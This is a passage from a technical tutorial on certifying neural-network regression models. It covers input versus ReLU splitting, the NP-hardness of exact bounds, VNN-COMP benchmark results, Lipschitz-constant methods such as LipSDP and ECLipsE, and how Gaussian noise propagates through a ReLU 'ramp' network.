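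In the ramp network, cutting the inputs at x = 0 is enough. For inputs between −0.5 and 0, both units output zero and the prediction is exactly 0. For inputs between 0 and 1.5, the first unit simply outputs x, and only the second is still unstable. Its input x − 1 now lies between −1 and 0.5, so its upper line is x/3, and we can choose x − 1 as its lower line. This gives

f(x) ≤ x − (x − 1) = 1
f(x) ≥ x − x/3 = 2x/3 ≥ 0

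Together, the two cases give the exact range, 0 to 1. Without the split, the best linear bounds were −0.125 and 1.125. The same split gives the exact range at any larger noise radius, where the unsplit bounds kept getting wider.

The bounding method matters as much as the split. Under CROWN's default rule, the second unit would get a lower slope of 0, and the upper bound would still be 1.5. Interval arithmetic does worse. Even above x = 1, where the prediction is constant, it gives a range of 1 − w to 1 + w for a piece of width w. Proving with intervals alone that the prediction stays below 1.01 would require cutting the stretch from x = 1 to x = 1.5 into more than 50 pieces. A better bound takes more computation per case but can greatly reduce the number of cases.

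### Splitting on inputs or on signs

The ramp network's first unit changes sign at x = 0, so both kinds of split divide the inputs at the same point. They can still give different bounds. If the solver fixes the first unit as active but leaves the second unit's range at −1.5 to 0.5, the lower bound on the prediction is 0.75x − 0.125. Over the original inputs, this falls to −0.5 at x = −0.5. That input doesn't belong to the case, because an active first unit requires x ≥ 0. A plain round of bound propagation still includes it, because it takes the minimum over the original input box without applying that constraint.

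The β in α,β-CROWN is a multiplier that remedies this. The method attaches β ≥ 0 to the condition x ≥ 0 and subtracts βx from the lower bound, which stays valid because βx can't be negative in this case. With β = 0.75, the terms in x cancel and the bound rises from −0.5 to −0.125. The input split gave an even higher bound of 0 because it also narrowed the second unit's range. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes this as a main advantage of input splits, since every layer's ranges are easy to recompute on the smaller box, whereas fixing a ReLU may not tighten the ranges in earlier layers.

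The drawback of input splitting is that the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of 5 inputs once produces 32 boxes, but doing so for 100 inputs produces about 10³⁰. For problems with many inputs, *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) therefore considers only ReLU splits, which were far more efficient in earlier experiments. Many regression MLPs take only a few measurements as input, so input splitting is a natural first choice for them.

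Whether splitting can give an exact answer also depends on the activation. ReLU splitting must eventually finish, because the network is affine once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed. Splitting a tanh leaves two curves that still need approximating. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that splitting on activations can improve the bounds for tanh and sigmoid networks but can't make the method complete, while input splitting works with any activation. For smooth networks, splitting the input into smaller boxes brings the bound as close to the true maximum as time allows, but may not reach it exactly.

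The order of the splits also affects the running time, because one split can determine whether several units are on or off. In the ramp network, x ≤ 0 turns off both units. A verifier that finds such splits early has fewer cases to check, and *Learning to Split* trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose the splits.

### Why no fast method works for every network

Computing the exact worst-case prediction is at least as hard as 3SAT, a problem in logic. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. 3SAT is NP-complete, so an algorithm that solved it in polynomial time could be used to solve every other problem in NP in polynomial time. No such algorithm is known, although a proposed solution to a 3SAT formula is easy to check.

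The link to neural networks is a recipe that turns any formula into a network. Give the network one input r for each variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The clause above becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − (1 − r₂) − r₃)

which is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 if all three are false. The inputs can also be fractions, though, and setting every input to 0.5 would make every clause equal 1. To rule this out, *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) uses another small piece of network for each variable:

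ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5

For r between 0 and 1, this is zero at the two ends and negative in between. The sum of all the clause terms and variable terms is a regression MLP with one hidden layer and one output. With k clauses, the sum is at most k, and it equals k only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So the MLP's largest prediction under L∞ noise of size 0.5, around the point where every input is 0.5, equals k exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for computing exact worst cases would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

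Katz and colleagues published the first proof of this kind in 2017, but it had gaps. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired them and showed that the problem stays hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. They also proved that the problem is in NP, because once each ReLU is assigned to one of its linear pieces, a linear program can check in polynomial time whether any input on those pieces gives a forbidden output.

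Even approximating the answer is hard in general. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, showed that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find the size of the smallest damaging perturbation to within a factor of about the natural logarithm of the number of neurons. They measured size as the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs. Fast methods can still certify a radius, but for some networks it will be far smaller than the true one.

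### What this means for one trained network

NP-completeness concerns how the running time grows over all possible networks, including ones built to encode logic puzzles, so a particular network may still be easy. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because one can try every combination of active and inactive units. In practice, only combinations of the unstable units need to be tried, so a network with thousands of ReLUs, of which 10 are unstable for the given noise, needs at most 1,024 linear programs.

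The noise radius can therefore matter more than the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues checked networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, most of which never changed sign under the allowed perturbations. In one test on a handwritten-digit classifier, they computed each unit's range for the actual noise ball. The solver examined about 2 cases per image and took 3.5 seconds in total. When they computed the ranges over all possible images instead, the solver examined about 650 cases per image and the average time rose to 58 seconds.

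Exact computation can also be hard for a small network. The fuel-consumption MLP described earlier had only 64 hidden units, yet exact methods gave no answer within 24 hours. That problem involved pairs of inputs anywhere in the domain, which probably left many more units unstable than a small ball around one input would have. A user cannot tell from the theorem whether exact methods will finish on a particular problem, and the practical way to find out is to run a verifier.

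### Results from the 2026 competition

The best public evidence on current tools comes from the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each instance specifies a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. A tool solves the instance by proving that the condition holds or by finding an input that violates it. A wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a right one earns. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools in 2026. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN also came first in 2025, when seven tools competed.

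The table shows four benchmarks whose networks output numerical predictions, followed by a hard image-classification benchmark for comparison.

| Benchmark | Networks | Allowed inputs | Best tool | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining useful life | 3 convolutional networks, 400 to 800 inputs | For robustness, 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40% | 62 of 62 (100%) | 62 of 62 (100%) |
| AC optimal power flow | 9 ReLU predictors joined to fixed physics formulas, 22 to 402 inputs | Demands near a known feasible case | 68 of 69 (98.6%) | 40 of 69 (58.0%) |
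| Databases and video streaming | 2 plain MLPs and 9 more complex networks, 1 to 308 inputs | A separate range for each property | 194 of 194 (100%) | 163 of 194 (84.0%) |
| Two-level lattice | 32 plain MLPs, 2 inputs | Each input between −2 and 2 | 32 of 32 (100%) | 32 of 32 (100%) |
| Certified-training images | 6 convolutional classifiers | Every pixel changes by up to 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 | 38 of 60 (63.3%) | 16 of 60 (26.7%) |

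Collins Aerospace supplied the remaining-useful-life networks, which take a series of sensor readings as input. Seven tools settled every instance, showing that 45 properties held and 17 did not. Some properties concern robustness, while others require the estimate to move in the right direction as a reading changes, or to stay in an expected range. The networks have hundreds of inputs, but at most 16 vary in a robustness instance, which makes the problem much smaller than the number of inputs suggests.

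In the power-flow benchmark, the part that makes the prediction uses only matrix multiplications and ReLUs, like an MLP. The benchmark's designers attached a second part that calculates how far the prediction violates the physical constraints, using sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids. The verifier has to bound both parts together, which is harder than bounding an MLP's output and may be why the tools' results differ so much. Ladner and colleagues give no numerical perturbation size for this benchmark or the database and streaming one.

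Two of the networks are plain MLPs that predict where a database record is stored. The other nine have a more complicated structure and either estimate how many records a query will return or choose the quality of a video stream. Each property either limits the prediction error over a range of inputs or requires a larger input to give a larger output. All 194 properties were true, so this benchmark tests a verifier's ability to prove properties but not to find counterexamples.

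The lattice benchmark is the most direct test of plain MLPs with one numerical output, but its networks are randomly generated, not trained on data. Verification tools also do well on trained MLPs with few inputs, such as the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which score possible turns for an aircraft avoiding a collision. Each network has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. When researchers first studied these networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

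Even networks built with the construction from the NP-completeness proof can be verified at moderate sizes. In one benchmark, such networks encode random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all 100 instances.

Comparing α,β-CROWN with another entrant, SuperSimple, shows roughly how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple tries an attack and then linear bounds with optimized slopes, but never splits. It settled 24.6% of the power-flow instances and 13.4% of the database and streaming instances, while α,β-CROWN settled 98.6% and 100%, respectively. Some of the difference comes from other refinements in α,β-CROWN, such as extra constraints that tighten the relaxation.

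Each competition instance tests only whether a stated limit holds, so settling it doesn't by itself give the exact worst case. A user can find the maximum by running a binary search over the limit. Queries with limits close to the true maximum are usually the hardest, because settling them requires the tightest bounds.

### How the choice of instances affects the percentages

None of these percentages estimates how often a tool would succeed on a user's own network, because benchmark designers choose instances partly for their difficulty. For the power-flow benchmark, they adjusted the perturbation size and the permitted violation until a simple gradient attack no longer found a counterexample. This removes many properties that are easy to refute, and 62 of the 68 that α,β-CROWN settled were true. In one image benchmark, the designers left out every instance that basic linear bounds could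 prove. Another benchmark consists of existing networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable units.

The certified-training benchmark shows how large the effect can be. Its designer first ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 properties. It settled about 95% of them and timed out on the other 5%. The benchmark then took a fixed number of instances from each range of running times, so 18 of its 60 instances (30%) had timed out. The best competition score of 63.3% was therefore achieved on deliberately difficult cases, and tools had only 6 minutes per instance on average.

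Entrants have some influence over which benchmarks are used. Teams may propose their own, and a benchmark enters the main track if at least half of the teams vote for it. The α,β-CROWN team helped design the database and streaming benchmark, on which its tool was the only one to settle every instance. Teams can also tune their tools to each benchmark, so someone running the same software with default settings on a new regression network may get worse results.

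## What does a Lipschitz constant prove?

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a prediction can change as the input changes. A number L is a valid limit on a region of inputs if

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ L‖a − b‖

for every pair of inputs a and b in the region. The smallest valid L is the network's Lipschitz constant there. Setting a = x + δ and b = x gives the deviation bound

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖

Noise of size up to r therefore changes the prediction by at most Lr, and a user who tolerates a deviation of ε can accept any noise up to ε/L. These guarantees can be false if L is underestimated, whereas an overestimate only weakens them.

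A global Lipschitz constant L covers every input, so new inputs don't need separate proofs. Once L is known, multiplying it by the maximum size of the input noise bounds how much the output can change.

The ramp network has slope 0, then 1, then 0 again, so its global constant is 1. In general, the constant on a convex region equals the greatest length of the gradient there, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains for differentiable functions. At x = 0.5 with noise of size up to 0.1, the global constant bounds the deviation by 0.1, which is exactly right. At x = 3 with noise up to 1, it gives a bound of 1, although the prediction doesn't move. The local constant between 2 and 4 is 0, which proves that the prediction stays at 1.

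The value of L depends on the norm, and the methods below mostly use L2. If the noise can instead change each of the n inputs by up to r (an L∞ limit), the bound becomes Lr√n.

### Multiplying the layers

The easiest way to bound L is to bound each layer separately. If h has constant L₁ and g has constant L₂, then

‖g(h(a)) − g(h(b))‖ ≤ L₂‖h(a) − h(b)‖ ≤ L₂L₁‖a − b‖

so the constant of the combined function is at most L₂L₁. For an affine layer, the constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch a vector. The bias cancels when we subtract one output from another. ReLU and tanh have constant 1. Sigmoid has constant 1/4, a value that Luo and colleagues give as a correction to earlier work that used 1. For a ReLU or tanh network this leaves

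L ≤ ‖Wₙ‖ × … × ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₀‖

The ramp network's first layer copies x to two units, which stretches a change in x by √2. Its last layer subtracts one unit from the other, which can also stretch a change by √2. The product is 2, twice the true constant.

The extra factor arises because the first layer never produces the change that the last layer stretches most. The last layer stretches by √2 only when its two inputs change by equal amounts in opposite directions. The first layer always changes them by equal amounts in the same direction, and without the ReLU the last layer would cancel these changes completely. A ReLU can prevent the cancellation by switching one unit off, but that also removes part of the change. Multiplying the layers' constants treats each layer as if it received the change it amplifies most, even when the previous layer cannot produce that change.

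In a deep network these errors multiply. An overestimate by a factor of 2 at each of ten steps makes the bound about 1,000 times too large. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from earlier papers in which the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants was too large by factors from about 10² to more than 10²⁰. It also uses a tiny network to show that the ratio of this product to the true constant has no upper limit. The network ReLU(−1000 × ReLU(1000x)) is zero for every x, so its true constant is zero, but the product is a million.

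The product also depends on the weights used to represent a function. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 does not change the output. Doing this to one unit of the ramp gives 0.01 × ReLU(100x) − ReLU(x − 1), whose layer product is about 100. The ramp can also be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), as in the discussion of interval bounds. The weights in this form are all 1 or −1, so its layer product is exactly 1.

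For a small trained network, the product may be usable. Kuang and colleagues computed a product of 26.78 for a handwritten-digit classifier with layers of 100 units. Searching for the best rescaling of the units lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A semidefinite-programming method gave 17.88 after almost five minutes.

### Using the slopes of the activations

The layer product treats an activation as any function whose slope lies between −1 and 1. ReLU, tanh and sigmoid never decrease, so their slopes lie between 0 and 1. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, which uses this narrower range.

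The ramp network is small enough to show the whole argument. Take two inputs that differ by d, and let p and q be the resulting changes in the outputs of the two hidden units. Because the slopes lie between 0 and 1, p and q both lie between 0 and d. This means that

p(p − d) ≤ 0 and q(q − d) ≤ 0

The change in the prediction is p − q. Now consider the identity

d² − (p − q)² + 2p(p − d) + 2q(q − d) = (d − p − q)²

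The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative, and the last two terms on the left can't be positive. Therefore d² − (p − q)² is at least zero, so the prediction changes by no more than the input does. This proves L ≤ 1, and 1 is the true constant.

The proof depended on choosing 2 as the multiplier for each slope constraint. LipSDP automates that choice. For a network with one hidden layer, it looks for nonnegative multipliers λᵢ and the smallest L such that

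‖d‖² − ‖W₁h‖²/L² + Σ λᵢhᵢ(hᵢ − (W₀d)ᵢ) ≥ 0

for every input change d and every list h of changes in the hidden units. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, this is equivalent to the matrix inequality

( I, −½W₀ᵀΛ )
( −½ΛW₀, Λ − W₁ᵀW₁/L² ) ⪰ 0

The symbol ⪰ 0 means that the matrix is positive semidefinite, so multiplying it on both sides by the same vector never gives a negative number. Finding the best multipliers under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle. Any multipliers that satisfy the inequality give a valid bound, even if they aren't the best, but a solver's rounding errors can make the bound invalid.

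LipSDP's bound does not depend on the biases. If both units of the ramp had the same bias, the network would compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) = 0, but LipSDP would still give a bound of 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that changing only the biases can move the true constant of a one-hidden-layer network from zero to a number proportional to its width, so a bound computed without the biases must be large enough for the worst choice of them.

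For a deeper network, the matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit, and computing time rises quickly. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, timed LipSDP on random networks with 60 units per layer. LipSDP took 28 seconds for 10 layers, 211 seconds for 20 and 417 seconds for 25. These times rise roughly with the cube of the depth, although the paper describes the growth as exponential. They still had to split networks of 30 or more layers into sections of 10 and multiply the sections' constants, which brings back some of the looseness of the layer product.

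### Why nobody computes the exact constant quickly

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proved that computing the exact L2 Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extended the result to the other standard norms, including L∞. It also showed that approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers.

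A deep network's Lipschitz constant can be hard to compute even if the network has few inputs. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that approximating the constant to within a factor of 22/21, or about 5%, is NP-hard for ReLU networks with just one input. The number of straight pieces in such a network's graph can double with each added layer, and the proof uses these pieces to encode every possible assignment of true and false values to the variables in a logical formula. The slope of the steepest piece then determines the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy.

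Unless P = NP, then, any polynomial-time method that always gives a valid upper bound must overestimate the Lipschitz constant of some networks. As with exact worst-case predictions, an exact answer may still be possible for a particular network. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) computes such answers with mixed-integer programming.

### Smaller problems and smaller regions

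ECLipsE, which Xu and Sivaranjani published in 2024, replaces LipSDP's large matrix inequality with a sequence of small ones. Each involves only the weights of two consecutive layers and a matrix that summarizes the earlier layers. For a fixed set of multipliers, the sequence is equivalent to the large inequality. ECLipsE's bound is looser because it picks the multipliers one layer at a time instead of all together, but the computation grows only linearly with depth.

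ECLipsE-Gen-Local, from 2025, adds information about where the inputs lie. Given a ball of radius r around x, it works through the network as follows:

1. For each unit in the layer, bound the Lipschitz constant of that unit's input with respect to x. If the bound is Lⱼ, the unit's input stays within Lⱼr of its value at the centre of the ball.
2. Use this range to narrow the limits on the activation's slope. A ReLU whose input stays positive has slope exactly 1, and one whose input stays negative has slope exactly 0. A tanh whose input stays between 1 and 2 has a slope between 0.07 and 0.42.
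3. Choose the layer's multipliers using the narrower limits, and pass the summary matrix to the next layer.

When x is within r = 1 of 3, both ReLUs in the ramp network stay active. Each has slope 1 and their contributions cancel, so the local Lipschitz constant is 0. Interval arithmetic could only place the same prediction between −1 and 3.

Xu and Sivaranjani tested the methods on randomly generated ReLU networks with 5 inputs and 2 outputs. The table shows their results for networks with 60 units per layer. The local bounds hold over a ball of radius 1. The "closed-form" version replaces the small semidefinite programs with formulas.

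| Method | Bound, 20 layers | Time | Bound, 25 layers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer product | 2,694 | Not reported | 106,596 | Not reported |
| LipSDP (global) | 1.6 | 211 s | 7.9 | 417 s |
| ECLipsE (global) | 4.8 | 37 s | 34 | 44 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, most accurate version | 3.8 | 55 s | 0.002 | 36 s |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, closed-form version | 23 | 0.3 s | 206 | 0.3 s |

On the shallowest of these networks, with 5 layers, ECLipsE's bound was 0.54 and LipSDP's was 0.45. At 20 and 25 layers, ECLipsE's bounds were three to four times larger than LipSDP's. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes ECLipsE's bounds as nearly as tight as LipSDP's, which fits the 5-layer result but not those at 20 and 25 layers.

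The local results are mixed. On the 25-layer network, the most accurate version showed that the function is almost flat over the ball, which no global method could show. But on 11 of the 20 small networks in the experiment, LipSDP's global bound was tighter than the best local bound, even though the local bound only had to hold over a much smaller region. Both bounds are valid over the ball, so a user with enough compute for both can use the smaller one.

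The methods still don't give practical bounds for very deep networks. For a network with 70 layers of 120 units, the most accurate local version took 24 minutes and gave a bound of 4,764. This is far below the layer product of 8 × 10¹⁴, but it still allows an input error of 0.001 to change the outputs by nearly 5. These networks are random and far deeper than most regression MLPs, so the results show more about how the methods scale than about how useful the bounds would be.

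The size of the ball matters a great deal. In a network with 5 layers of 128 units, the most accurate local bound fell as follows:

| Radius of the ball | 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/25 | 1/125 | 1/625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified bound | 12.2 | 9.2 | 1.6 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.235 |

The true local constant can't be smaller than the norm of the gradient at the centre, which was 0.235, so the certified bound at a radius of 1/625 is exact to three decimal places. At a radius of 1/5, the certified bound limits the output change to 0.32, while the layer product of 67 would allow 13.4. In a 30-layer network, the certified bound dropped from about 85,000 at a radius of 1/5 to 0.009 at 1/25, presumably because the method could fix the slopes of far more units in the smaller ball.

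A single Lipschitz constant combines all the inputs, which makes little sense when they have different units, such as a car's weight in kilograms and its engine size in litres. Xu and Sivaranjani's method can also bound the effect of chosen inputs on chosen outputs. If Lᵢ bounds the change in the prediction per unit change in input i alone, and each input i changes by δᵢ, then changing the inputs one at a time shows that the prediction moves by at most L₁|δ₁| + … + Lₙ|δₙ|. Each sensor can then have its own error limit in its own units.

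### Sampled estimates are not certificates

A much faster approach is to compute the gradient at many random inputs and take the largest norm. No gradient norm can exceed L, so this gives a lower bound on L and can't prove a deviation guarantee, which needs an upper bound.

Sampling can still come close to the exact constant. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) compares sampled values with exact ones on small networks that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. With one hidden layer of 8 units, 5,000 samples gave 77.080, and the exact constant was 77.085. With two hidden layers of 20 units, 150,000 samples gave 277, while the exact constant was 350. A version that concentrates its samples in promising regions reached 290. A user who has only the sampled value cannot tell whether it is 0.007% or 21% too low.

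CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates the maximum gradient norm near an input. It samples gradient norms there and fits an extreme-value distribution, a statistical model of the largest values in a sample. The estimate can exceed every sampled value but still fall below the true maximum, so it is not a certified upper bound. It can also exceed the true maximum, so unlike the largest sampled value, it is not a guaranteed lower bound either.

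A steeper version of the ramp shows how sampling can miss the largest slope. The network ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.001, with a slope of 1,000, and is flat everywhere else. If we draw 1,000 inputs uniformly between −5 and 5, there is about a 90% chance that none lands on the steep part. Every sampled gradient is then zero, and fitting a curve to those zeros will not produce an estimate of 1,000. LipSDP avoids this problem because it works from the weights and covers all inputs.

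### Networks with a small constant by design

One can build a network whose Lipschitz constant can't exceed a chosen value L, instead of estimating the constant after training. A common approach is to make each weight matrix orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so its spectral norm is exactly 1. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The Cayley transform, for example, takes any square matrix B with Bᵀ = −B and returns the orthogonal matrix (I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹, so the weight matrix stays orthogonal as training adjusts B. With ReLU activations, the whole network has a constant of at most 1, and multiplying its output by L changes that limit to L. Averaging a model's predictions over deliberately added noise also limits how fast they change.

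However, the limit also prevents the network from fitting anything steeper. Suppose the true relationship is the ramp and we restrict the network to L = 0.5. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the true value rises by 1, but the prediction can rise by at most 0.5. The errors at the two ends must therefore add up to at least 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more, however much data we use or however large the network is.

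Constrained networks can also perform worse than their Lipschitz limit allows. Kuang and colleagues tested this on autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it from them. All the networks had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, in a norm learned during training. With each image compressed to 32 numbers, principal component analysis (PCA), which gives the best reconstruction possible with an affine function, had a mean squared error of 0.0172. Six existing constrained designs had errors between 0.0172 and 0.0202, so their nonlinear activations gave essentially no improvement over PCA.

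Kuang and colleagues' own design reached 0.0133. It replaces each activation with a sine and a cosine, which together preserve the length of small changes, and it penalizes the layer product during training. Two of the six other designs also use length-preserving activations but only matched PCA, so that property can't fully explain the result. The results come from one set of digit images, but they show that much of the lost accuracy came from the particular designs rather than the limit of 1.

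### Gaussian noise

The deviation bound alone gives no finite limit under Gaussian noise, because ‖δ‖ can be arbitrarily large. But a Lipschitz constant also limits how often large deviations occur. Suppose each input has an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and L is a global constant in the L2 norm. Writing f for the noisy prediction f(x + e) and Ef for its mean, the Gaussian concentration inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives

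P(|f − Ef| ≥ t) ≤ 2exp(−t²/(2σ²L²))

The proof starts from the fact that, for any number s,

E[exp(s(f − Ef))] ≤ exp(s²σ²L²/2)

This holds with equality when f is affine with a gradient of length L, because the prediction is then Gaussian with standard deviation σL. The hard part of the theorem is proving it for every other function with the same constant. For positive s, Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that f − Ef is at least t by exp(s²σ²L²/2 − st). The best choice is s = t/(σ²L²), which gives exp(−t²/(2σ²L²)). The same argument covers deviations below the mean, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2.

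For the ramp network at x = 0.5 with σ = 0.1, the mean prediction is 0.5. The prediction differs from this mean by 0.3 or more only when the noise is at least three standard deviations from zero.

| | Probability of a deviation of 0.3 or more |
|---|---|
| True value | 0.0027 |
| Bound with the true constant, L = 1 | 0.022 |
| Bound with the layer product, L = 2 | 0.65 |

Even with the exact constant, the bound is about eight times too large. Doubling L makes it almost useless, because L is squared in the exponent. For the bound to guarantee that the prediction stays within t of its mean with 99% probability, t must be about 3.26σL, which is 0.33 for L = 1 and 0.65 for L = 2. The guarantee for L = 2 is worthless because the ramp's prediction is always within 0.5 of 0.5.

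The inequality is most useful when there are many inputs, because it doesn't depend on the number of inputs. In the earlier example, the function sums 100 inputs with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 0.1. Its Lipschitz constant is 10, and a typical noise vector has a length of about 1, so the deviation bound allows an error of about 10. The concentration inequality limits the error to 3.26 with 99% probability, not far above the true figure of 2.58.

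The inequality needs a global constant, because Gaussian noise can carry the input out of any ball on which a local bound holds. It also assumes Gaussian noise, so it doesn't cover a sensor that occasionally returns a wildly wrong reading. It limits how far a noisy prediction is from the mean noisy prediction, which may differ from the clean one. For example, the ramp network predicts 1 for a clean input at x = 1, but with σ = 0.1 its mean prediction is about 0.96, because noise can lower the prediction there but never raise it.

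## How does random input noise change the mean and spread of predictions?

The concentration inequality bounds how far a noisy prediction falls from its mean, but it gives neither the mean nor the typical spread. Moment propagation calculates both by starting with the mean and covariance of the noisy input and computing the mean and covariance of each layer's values in turn. The diagonal of the covariance matrix contains each value's variance, and the other entries measure how strongly each pair of values rises and falls together. The result is exact for a network with one hidden layer and Gaussian noise, but approximate for deeper networks, where a guarantee also requires a separate bound on the approximation error.

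### Exact formulas for one hidden layer

If the input x to an affine layer has mean μ and covariance Σ, then the output Wx + b has mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ. This holds for any distribution of x with a finite covariance, and if x is Gaussian, the output is Gaussian too.

For a ReLU, suppose the unit's input z is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. Let φ be the standard normal density, and let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. Then

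E[ReLU(z)] = mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s)
E[ReLU(z)²] = (m² + s²)Φ(m/s) + msφ(m/s)

The variance is the second quantity minus the square of the first. To derive the first formula, write z = m + su, where u is standard normal. The unit is active when u > −m/s, which has probability Φ(m/s), so m contributes mΦ(m/s). The integral of uφ(u) over the same range is φ(m/s), so su contributes sφ(m/s).

The formula also shows how noise shifts the mean output. A ReLU whose input is exactly 0 outputs 0, but if noise gives that input a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean output is 0.1φ(0) ≈ 0.04. This is why the ramp network's mean prediction is about 0.96 at x = 1, where the second unit is at its corner.

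For the ramp network at x = 0.5 with σ = 1, the first unit's input has mean 0.5 and the second's has mean −0.5, both with standard deviation 1. The formulas give the first unit a mean output of 0.6978 and a variance of 0.5534, and the second a mean output of 0.1978 and a variance of 0.1705. The mean prediction is therefore 0.6978 − 0.1978 = 0.5.

To calculate the variance of the prediction, we need the covariance between the two units, because they share the same noise. They tend to be high together, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of their variation. If we treated them as independent, we would get a variance of 0.5534 + 0.1705 = 0.724, which is impossible because the prediction always lies between 0 and 1 and so has a variance of at most 0.25.

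When two units receive the same noise with the same standard deviation s, and the first has the larger mean input, the average product of their outputs is

E[y₁y₂] = m₁sφ(m₂/s) + (m₁m₂ + s²)Φ(m₂/s)

For the ramp network this is 0.4074, so the covariance is 0.4074 − 0.6978 × 0.1978 = 0.2694. The variance of the prediction is 0.5534 + 0.1705 − 2 × 0.2694 = 0.185, and the standard deviation is 0.43.

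Assuming that units are independent can also make the computed variance too small. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a network that copies one input to m units and averages them. The output equals the input, so it has the same variance, but the independence assumption gives that variance divided by m.

### From a series to a closed formula

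Frey and Hinton published the single-unit formulas for neural networks in 1999. A formula for the covariance of two ReLUs with partly correlated inputs came only in 2024, when *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, by Wright, Nakahira and Moura, expressed it as an infinite series in the correlation ρ between the inputs. The first term is ρs₁s₂Φ(m₁/s₁)Φ(m₂/s₂), and further terms add precision. They checked the series against numerical integration for two inputs with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.5. The first term alone was off by at most 0.020 and the first four terms together by at most 0.0004, while an approximation from 2019 was off by up to 0.116.

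Two papers from 2026 give exact formulas instead. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory) covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, including the perfectly correlated case above. Kuang and Lin also cover several other activations and layers with skip connections. For most pairs of units, both papers' formulas require numerically evaluating the probability that two correlated Gaussian variables both fall below given limits.

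The table compares results for the ramp network with σ = 1. The tangent method replaces the network with its tangent line at the clean input, and the two series rows use the exact variance of each unit.

| Method | Variance of the prediction |
|---|---|
| Tangent at x = 0.5 | 1 |
| Units treated as independent | 0.724 |
| Covariance series, one term | 0.297 |
| Covariance series, four terms | 0.178 |
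| Exact formula | 0.185 |

The tangent method fails here because most noise samples move the input past a corner. With σ = 0.1, the noise almost never moves it that far, and the tangent method's variance of 0.01 is correct to many decimal places.

Thompson and McCrory tested their formulas on a trained network with 2 inputs and 12 hidden units that estimates the health of lithium-ion batteries. They compared the computed means and variances with simulations for 40 test samples. When they raised the number of simulated inputs from 1,000 to a million, the disagreement fell by a factor of about 32 for the mean and 31 for the variance. Random sampling error should fall by a factor of √1,000, or about 32, so the remaining disagreement came from the simulation.

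Given the exact mean and variance, Chebyshev's inequality also bounds the probability that a prediction differs from its mean by t or more. The bound is the variance divided by t², which is 0.01/0.09 = 0.11 for the ramp network with σ = 0.1 and t = 0.3. The true probability is 0.0027, and the Lipschitz constant gave a tighter bound of 0.022. Chebyshev's inequality is loose because it has to hold for every distribution with that variance.

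### Where exactness ends

The values are no longer Gaussian after a hidden layer. With σ = 1, the ramp network's prediction is exactly 0 about 31% of the time, exactly 1 equally often, and in between the other 38%. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would put about 25% of its probability outside the range from 0 to 1.

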